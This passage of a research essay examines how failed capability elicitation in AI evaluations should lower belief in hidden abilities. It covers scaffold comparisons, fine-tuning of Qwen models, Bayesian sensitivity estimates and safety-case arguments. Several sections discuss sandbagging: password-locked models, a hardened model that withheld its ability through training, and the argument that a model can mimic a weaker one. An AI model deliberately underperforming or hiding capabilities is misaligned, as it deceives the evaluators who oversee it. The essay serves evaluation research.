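The judgement depends on what the team did in that month. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to begin with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting independently, and then to read and sort the failures. METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would correct it on nearly any task. Examples are refusals, badly formatted commands and truncated task descriptions. The evaluator should fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the attempt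 as a success. A failure with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, counts against the model.

Counting some failures as successes adds a margin to the score without all the extra training. But this works only if evaluators can tell those failures from real ones, and METR says it hadn't tested whether they can. Its list of real failures includes trouble using information from earlier in a task, which the scaffold can also cause, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. As a check, METR proposed that another team later try to beat the first team's score.

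### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

METR has since made such a check on its scaffolds, though not on fine-tuning. By 2026 it was reporting its results as time horizons. To estimate one, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A time horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, since it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Nor does it mean that anyone can safely hand over every shorter task.

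Most of METR's measurements use two general scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model compare them. Critics reasonably asked whether the companies' own coding agents, which engineers had spent far longer refining, would do better. In February 2026, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

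To compare two scaffolds, the researcher randomly resampled the results many times and calculated both time horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier trials of Claude Code with two older Claude models, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, hadn't shown major improvements either.

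METR's scaffolds had a small advantage in this comparison. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each company's agent was compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds. That is the right comparison for judging whether METR's published estimates are too low.

The researcher looked for faults that might have lowered the results for Claude Code and Codex. Some correct answers had failed because of stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, so the researcher quadrupled the limit, but the time horizon barely changed. METR's versions of both agents were rough, and better prompting might have given moderate gains. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI made for Codex, might also have used Codex better than GPT-5 did, though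 the researcher doubted that it would double the time horizon.

Claude Code and Codex are also designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more work if the user wanted, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its checklist to the end, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. These agents may therefore work better for ordinary customers than the test suggests.

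The comparison could easily miss a moderate gain. METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the estimates for single models, because the errors tend to be correlated. The same should hold for two scaffolds with one model. Even so, the comparison would probably not detect an improvement of a third. The result does rule out a gain as large as those on the hacking benchmarks, where a new scaffold tripled GPT-4o's score.

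Changing the tasks had more effect than changing the scaffold. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and switched testing software, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes such changes mostly to the new tasks and to chance. On the new tasks, the two kinds of software gave nearly the same time horizons for the three models that METR ran in both: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3.

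### Two studies that found larger effects

Other comparisons have found that scaffolds matter much more, but unevenly. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published predictions before collecting the data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The study ran five models in three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a full plan and then carry it out.

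Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points on the harder questions, although Starace had expected the strongest models to depend least on the scaffold. The gap for GPT-5.5, a comparable model, was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 6 and 17. On the harder questions, the multi-role scaffold clearly beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

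Part of the gap for Opus 4.7 may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work. Because of an oversight in the set-up, ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had identical tools. Those two helped Opus 4.7 by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the tools mattered most. But their results differed for other models. Gemini scored 86.0% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75.2% in the multi-role scaffold. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it planned first, well below its results in the other two scaffolds.

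The study also ran every model with reasoning mode off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan and review its work could be replacing some of the reasoning the model would normally do itself. The gaps might therefore shrink with reasoning on, but nobody has repeated the study that way.

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public table of agents' scores and costs. They mostly compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for the benchmark and the price of each run, they found that the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did.

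That last finding depends on which scaffolds happen to be on the leaderboard, and a poor general scaffold would make all the others look good. The differences between benchmarks are more informative. On a test of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, another specialised scaffold improved some models and hurt others. Two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed.

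Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code, so that the models and the scaffold come to suit each other, though they can't show this. If so, METR's result suggests that the benefit doesn't extend to every long task. The baselines also differed, since METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that already worked well for Opus 4.5, while the leaderboard compared it with scaffolds that may not have.

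### When extra effort adds little

Extra effort seems to add little when the developer has already trained the model heavily as an agent, the default scaffold is sound, and the tasks resemble those used in training. METR's comparison of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 met all three conditions. Both models came from companies that sell coding agents, METR had developed its scaffolds over years, and its tasks are mainly software and research problems that a program can score. METR notes that developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning and do so extensively.

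Heavy training isn't enough if either of the other conditions is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a strong agent, but it did badly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in a scaffold that discarded its reasoning. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks, partly because the models see poorly. An evaluator can't assume that failing to improve a model on software tasks is strong evidence about tasks like these.

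METR's reassuring results are a poor guide to a model built as a tool, because such a model has had no training as an agent. The raw GPT-4 is a closer comparison, and its score rose sixfold with further training, though some of that gain presumably came from learning to follow instructions, which a chat model can already do. Qwen3-8B is a better comparison because it was already a finished assistant and still gained a great deal from fine-tuning on recordings of agents.

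The default scaffold is also more likely to be a bad fit, since it assumes the model knows how to call tools. METR warned in 2024 that a model trained to be a helpful assistant will usually do very badly on long independent tasks until somebody elicits the ability properly. METR lists many of the failures such a model would show as spurious: insisting that it can't use the internet, waiting for a person's approval, or writing instructions for somebody else to follow. METR considers a failed month moderately good evidence, but its protocol has the team fix such habits, by fine-tuning if necessary, before counting failures. A failed month of work only on prompts and scaffolds for a chat model is therefore weaker evidence.

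## What the cases have in common and how much a failure should lower belief

METR's checks show that a low estimate can hold up after a lot of extra work, while the Qwen models show that one can be overturned within months. Two further results help explain the difference. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) lists scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands scaffold. The released model scored 6.4%, the SWE-Gym team's version 20.6%, and Skywork's version 38.0%. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes further reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was already a strong software agent at release and improved by only 6 to 9 points.

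The table has the low estimates that later work overturned at the top, and the estimates that barely moved at the bottom.

| Model and test | First estimate | Later estimate | Same weights? | What had been wrong | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, software bugs | 9.4% | 42.2% | Yes | About 300 training tasks, no teacher model | Eight months, 18,000 recordings |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, software bugs | 10.6% | 52.7% | Yes | Only 491 recordings | 313,000 recordings |
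| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, software bugs | 20.6% | 38.0% | Yes | Only 491 recordings | A new training set |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 0.05 | 1.00 | Yes | No tools and no room to reason | A new scaffold, 20 attempts |
| GPT-4o, school hacking puzzles | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | Yes | The model saw only its last five actions | Several weeks of scaffold work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Yes | The scaffold discarded the model's reasoning | Two settings |
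| Oak, a password-locked agent, hacking puzzles | Missed | Up 36 points | Yes | The testers ran out of time | One recording |
| gpt-oss-120b, professional hacking challenges | Slight gain from training | No better result published | Yes | Nothing established | Few known attempts |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, software bugs | 57–64% | 67–70% | Yes | Little | Training on 2,699 tasks |
| GPT-4, METR's agent tasks | 30% | 38% | Yes | Little | Three stages of scaffold work |
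| GPT-4, copying itself | Ineffective | Still ineffective | No, a later version | Nothing that mattered | Several retests |
| Opus 4.5, METR's time horizon | 320 minutes | No clear change | Yes | Nothing found | Anthropic's own scaffold |

### Where low estimates fell and where they held

The models that gained most from further training had received little training as agents before release. As released, they fixed between 1% and 23% of the bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained gpt-oss-120b and Opus 4.5 heavily on long tasks with tools, so outsiders who worked on them were partly repeating what the developers had done.

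Some of this contrast arises because a model that already fixes 64% of the bugs has less room to improve. *LEGO-RL*'s training removed between 15% and 22% of the remaining failures, depending on the scaffold. DeepSWE's reinforcement learning removed a similar share of Qwen3-32B's failures, about 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on CoderForge's recordings removed 47% of Qwen3-32B's failures, but that gain came from imitating a much better agent, and a model that is already strong has fewer better agents to imitate.

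The amount of training data made a big difference. Suppose we count a model as a competent software agent if it fixes at least 35% of the bugs. Five of the attempts on Qwen models used fewer than 4,000 tasks or recordings, and none reached 35%, although later teams got the same models past it. Nine attempts used at least 13,000 recordings, and eight reached 35%. The exception started from a version of Qwen3-8B that tended to reason for too long.

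GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-120b were both heavily trained, but a bad scaffold still made them look less capable than they were. Without memory or tools, any model's ability can be greatly underestimated.

Several cases also showed signs that training had stopped too soon. CTF-Dojo's scores were still rising with every batch of recordings, and the reasons for SWE-Lego's failures kept changing until the last pass through the data.

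Few of the fixes took much work. OpenAI changed two settings, and the UK testers needed one recording to restore Oak's hacking ability. Most of the delay came from working out what was wrong, and an evaluator with a deadline can't easily find time for that.

### What the published cases leave out

The table can't show how often low estimates are wrong, because it contains only published cases. A retest that triples a score makes a better paper than one that finds nothing new, which usually isn't written up. METR is unusual in having published several null results.

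Suppose outsiders recheck 100 low estimates and overturn 20 of them. If they publish 16 of the 20 reversals and eight of the 80 confirmations, readers see 24 retests, two-thirds of which overturned the estimate, although the true rate was one in five.

Teams also pick models that they expect to improve, which is partly why so many chose Qwen. When several teams work on one model, people remember the best score, and some of that score is luck. But low estimates look safer than they are, because criminals don't publish their successes, companies often keep theirs private, and nobody goes back to most weak models.

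Readers often can't tell which low estimates need rechecking. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the testers had turned reasoning on.

One remedy is to register an evaluation before running it, as medical researchers do with drug trials. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. With a public register of elicitation attempts, outsiders could at least count those that never led to a published result. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a smaller step within the UK AI Security Institute, where researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

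### A worked estimate

An evaluator has to define the hidden capability before calculating how much a failed elicitation should lower belief in it. A usable definition would be that the model can fix 35% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified after training that costs less than $50,000. The evaluator then needs a prior, or starting belief, about whether the model has this capability.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, describe a low-effort way to inform the prior belief that a model can act as an agent. They tested base models, which have had no training as assistants, without changing their weights. They presented each task as a log for the model to continue, starting with the first few steps of another model's attempt. If the model repeated itself or submitted nothing, they gave it one hint. Six base models fixed between 4% and 39% of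 the bugs in a single attempt.

In OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B-Base fixed 33% of the bugs, while the larger but older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base fixed 4%. An evaluator should therefore start with a higher prior that the first can act as an agent. It also still ranked higher after Qin and colleagues gave both models the same light fine-tuning. But the borrowed opening steps can point a model to the right files, which raises its score a little, and a low score doesn't prove that a model can't do better. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, scored lower than Qwen3-8B as released but higher after training.

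The developer also knows what data the model was pretrained on. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through pretraining, and its score rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced agent-like recordings and longer texts. If a supposed chat model has seen such recordings in pretraining, its developer should raise the prior that it can act as an agent.

Take a prior of 40%. The updating formula from Bayes' theorem then gives these beliefs that the model has the hidden capability:

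| Sensitivity of each attempt | After one failure | After two independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 6% | Under 1% |

Six or seven independent failed attempts with a sensitivity of 0.3 would lower belief about as far as one with a sensitivity of 0.9. This is a good reason to spend a budget on one careful attempt, unless the weak attempts differ enough that some avoid the mistakes that others make.

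Repeated attempts usually don't differ much from each other. Suppose an attempt has a 0.3 chance of detecting a capable model. It fails because the training environment was faulty, and the evaluator runs it again in the same environment. The second run might detect one in twenty of the capable models that the first run missed. A second failure would then lower the belief that the model can act as an agent from 32% to about 31%.

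Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts trials as independent only if evaluators rerun the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur calls counting these prompts as separate trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. The cases suggest that the second attempt should also have a different scaffold, and preferably a different team, because a new seed doesn't help if both runs use a scaffold that discards the model's memory.

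Evaluators also rarely know a method's sensitivity, the probability that it elicits an ability the model has. If the sensitivity could be 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, one failure lowers belief that the model can act as an agent from 40% to about 21%. A second failure with the same method lowers it to about 14%. If the sensitivity were known to be 0.6, the average of the two, the second failure would lower belief to about 10%. The second failure lowers belief less when the sensitivity is uncertain because the first failure is some evidence that the method is weak.

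False successes complicate this. Kaur multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

after each independent failure, where q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the rate at which the procedure appears to succeed on models without the ability. If q₀ is small, it hardly matters. But with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.85, a failure lowers belief from 40% only to about 31%, because nearly every model passes, capable or not. The tic-tac-toe test in the UK exercise was of this kind.

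How far belief must fall before release depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under Kaur's rule, a developer should release a model if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from a harmful release. From a prior of 40%, a failure at a sensitivity of 0.9 leaves odds of 1 to 15, so the developer should release if a harmful release would be up to 15 times as bad as a needless delay. A failure at a sensitivity of 0.3 justifies release only if a harmful release would be no more than about twice as bad. If it would be 100 times as bad, belief has to fall below 1%, which even a very good single attempt won't achieve from that prior.

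### What sensitivity to assume

The Qwen results allow a rough guess at how sensitive different kinds of attempt are to the ability to fix 35% of the bugs. With changes to prompts and scaffolds alone, Qwen3-8B fixed between 3.6% and 9.8% of the bugs, so the sensitivity of that approach for an untrained model is probably below 0.1. Training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples failed in all five attempts. That doesn't rule out a sensitivity as high as 0.4, but 0.1 to 0.2 seems more likely.

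Supervised fine-tuning on 13,000 or more good recordings succeeded in eight of nine attempts, which would suggest a success probability of about 0.9. That figure is too high, since teams whose training went badly had less reason to publish. *Skywork-SWE* also lists a team, SWE-Dev, that got Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only to 23.4%, less than half of what the same weights later reached. A probability of 0.7 seems more reasonable for a single competent attempt, and it applies only where a strong teacher and many training tasks exist. These numbers are judgements, and 0.5 or 0.8 would also be reasonable in place of 0.7.

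An evaluator can report several facts that should change the guess, and the most useful is the result of a known-answer test. Kaur makes the same point using the medical term "positive control", meaning a case in which the test ought to succeed, and observes that laboratories often build models to serve as such controls but almost never publish how often their method worked on them.

Elicitation methods can score very highly on known-answer tests. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) changed one component of each model's internal activity to match an honest reference. On 11 password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the locked and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. However, 11 successes out of 11 are consistent with a sensitivity as low as 0.76, and the models came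 from only three families. The component to change also depended on how the model had learned to underperform. A known-answer test should therefore use the kind of failure the evaluator is worried about. For a chat model with no agent training, the best control is a similar model that somebody has already turned into an agent.

Trying a range of settings matters more for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. Tao and colleagues chose supervised fine-tuning partly because reinforcement learning can collapse if its settings are slightly wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble getting PPO, one of the most common reinforcement-learning methods, to work on their locked models, even though simpler methods recovered most of the hidden ability. If they had tried only PPO, they might have concluded that reinforcement learning could not recover the ability. A report of a failure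 with one learning rate and one method therefore deserves a lower sensitivity than a report of a failure with five of each.

Repeating training with different seeds protects against bad luck, which is most likely when early successes are rare, but it doesn't help if every run has the same flaw. A flat learning curve raises the estimated sensitivity only if the report also gives the number of attempts and successes, and if somebody tried to train past the plateau.

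The budget for an elicitation attempt should match an attacker's, in both working time and compute. DeepSWE's run cost about $18,000, so a failed attempt on a $500 budget is weak evidence about what someone could achieve with $20,000. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of its attempt on gpt-oss-120b, so it is hard to judge how likely that attempt was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

Finally, a failure is stronger evidence if it occurred in several environments. The released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 64.0% in OpenHands and 57.2% in OpenCode, another coding scaffold. *LEGO-RL* also reports that another company's model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, beat the untuned model it was compared with by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the scaffold that its makers use, but lost by 0.4 points in OpenHands. An evaluator who tested KAT-Coder only in OpenHands would have concluded that the extra training had not helped.

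The AI Security Institute's protocol covers much of this. Its checklist includes setting a proper baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study, keeping test answers out of the training data, and finding and fixing glaring failures before drawing conclusions. Each step would have prevented a mistake in the cases. Reading the failed runs of gpt-oss-120b as a pilot study would have revealed the calls to a missing tool. A proper baseline would have kept Palisade's later paper from attributing GPT-4's old score to GPT-4o. An evaluator can follow all these steps and still not know how often the method misses a real ability, so a known-answer test is also needed.

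### Whether any failure can show inability

Researchers disagree about how much a failed attempt can prove. Some consider failure after fine-tuning strong evidence whenever good examples are available. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we need a science of evals* argues that many well-known failures to elicit an ability came from prompting alone, and that fairly simple supervised fine-tuning would have fixed them. Results from password-locked models support this, since one good example often unlocked a programming skill.

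The Qwen models support this claim only for skills that a model already has. For those skills, results with good examples are strong evidence, but a model that must learn the skill needs many more examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had 491 good examples and still fixed only 10.6% of the bugs.

The examples may also be of the wrong kind. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that a model can do worse by imitating people than by using methods that suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Training on recordings of those experts might have taught the agents to check less often and so lowered their results. Recordings of another model avoid some of this problem, which may be one reason they worked so well for Qwen.

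The opposing view is that no finite amount of effort can show that a model lacks an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that behavioural tests set a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a weaker model, and pushing it harder won't reveal the difference, though a better evaluator might. So anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model isn't hiding it.

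This argument is logically sound, and the hardened Qwen model, which withheld its ability through hundreds of training steps, shows that the worry has some practical basis. But the argument applies equally to every model, including one that can barely write a sentence, so it can't help in choosing between them. Most of the failures in the table also had more ordinary causes, such as too few recordings or a scaffold that threw away the model's notes. Concealment is a serious concern for a strong model that understands it is being tested, but not for a small translation model that has never worked as an agent and so has no such skill to conceal.

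The cases also suggest that some failures are useful evidence. The 2023 estimate that GPT-4 couldn't copy itself has held for more than three years, despite better scaffolds and a stronger version of the model. Kaur argues that finding no dangerous capability can be strong evidence when the procedure nearly always succeeds on dangerous models and rarely on safe ones. On this view, the useful question is how sensitive a particular attempt was, which people can measure.

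### Whose efforts a failure rules out

Redwood Research compares evaluators who attack their own model with the adversaries they stand in for. The evaluators' failure is evidence only about adversaries with no more skill and labour than they have. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model and are more skilled. If such a team fails, the terrorists very likely would too.

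The cases fit this well if skill and labour mean what the team actually spent on the problem. Meta is much richer than most attackers, but its researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo with a bare prompt, and two Google researchers later got far better results from the same model with a better scaffold. The UK testers knew how to unlock Oak but ran out of time. A description of the work is therefore better evidence of effort than a company's reputation.

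For gpt-oss-120b, Redwood's argument supports a fairly strong conclusion about criminals working alone, who have neither OpenAI's training system nor its staff. It supports a weaker conclusion about a company that spends six months on the problem with a better scaffold. The argument is weakest for the combined efforts of everyone, because Redwood doubts that any developer can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better methods for anybody to use.

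The team can use those published methods too, so it can stay ahead of lone attackers if it repeats its tests from time to time. Redwood adds that this works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once the developer releases the weights, a new test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can't take the model back. Anyone who downloaded Qwen3-8B kept it throughout the eight months in which other teams found out how to train it.

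Evaluators usually add a margin for later progress, as METR does in its protocol. The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A developer that relies on a failed attempt should therefore allow for a model considerably stronger than the one it tested.

No single margin fits all the cases, though. Tripling Qwen3-8B's 9.4% gives 28%, well short of the 42.2% the model reached. Tripling GPT-4's 30% on METR's tasks gives 90%, but months of scaffold work raised the score only to 38%. The margin should be largest for a model with little agent training, which is unfortunate because a low score from such a model reassures developers.

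### Arguments from inability in safety cases

Developers have begun to put this kind of reasoning into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard argument from inability. Testers list the ways the model could cause a disaster, design easier tasks that it would have to master first, and show that it fails them even after fine-tuning.

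That conclusion needs further premises. One is that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability, which is a claim about sensitivity. Others are that the testers are about as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies, and that the model won't gain the ability later through learning or modification. If each of the argument's six premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%.

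Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) made such an argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They distinguish underestimates caused by too little effort from evaluators from those caused by the model deliberately underperforming. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, they recommend that evaluators keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until easily fixed failures disappear and further work brings little gain. Ideally, evaluators would stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement.

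They also list ways their own argument could fail. A government might have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training data than the evaluators have. The examples might not suit the model, or the fine-tuning might not converge. Their main protection is to set the danger threshold low enough that a model below it would still not be dangerous after a moderate later gain. They admit that the template treats each claim as true or false, and suggest that assigning probabilities would be more accurate. Reporting a sensitivity would be a natural first step.

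OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b is a real example. The model card says that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the adversarial fine-tuning and concluded that the model hadn't reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity. By the strictest of Goemans and colleagues' standards, the hacking test stopped too early, since Wallace and colleagues named better scaffolds as a likely source of further gains. But the model was so far from the threshold that a moderate gain wouldn't have reached it, and the template recommends a margin like this as protection.

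OpenAI also argued that the release added little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, because some other open-weight model already scored about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests. This argument doesn't depend on the model being incapable, and it holds even if the elicitation was poor, as long as it was equally poor for the other models. In fact, OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison probably understates what the others can do.

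*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that arguments from inability will dominate early safety cases and then fade, because models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Developers will then have to argue that their controls prevent harm, or that the model reliably behaves well. Those arguments are of little use for open-weight models, since anyone can remove the controls and retrain the behaviour. A developer who publishes a small model as a tool will probably keep relying on arguments from inability, which depend on how good the failed elicitation attempt was.
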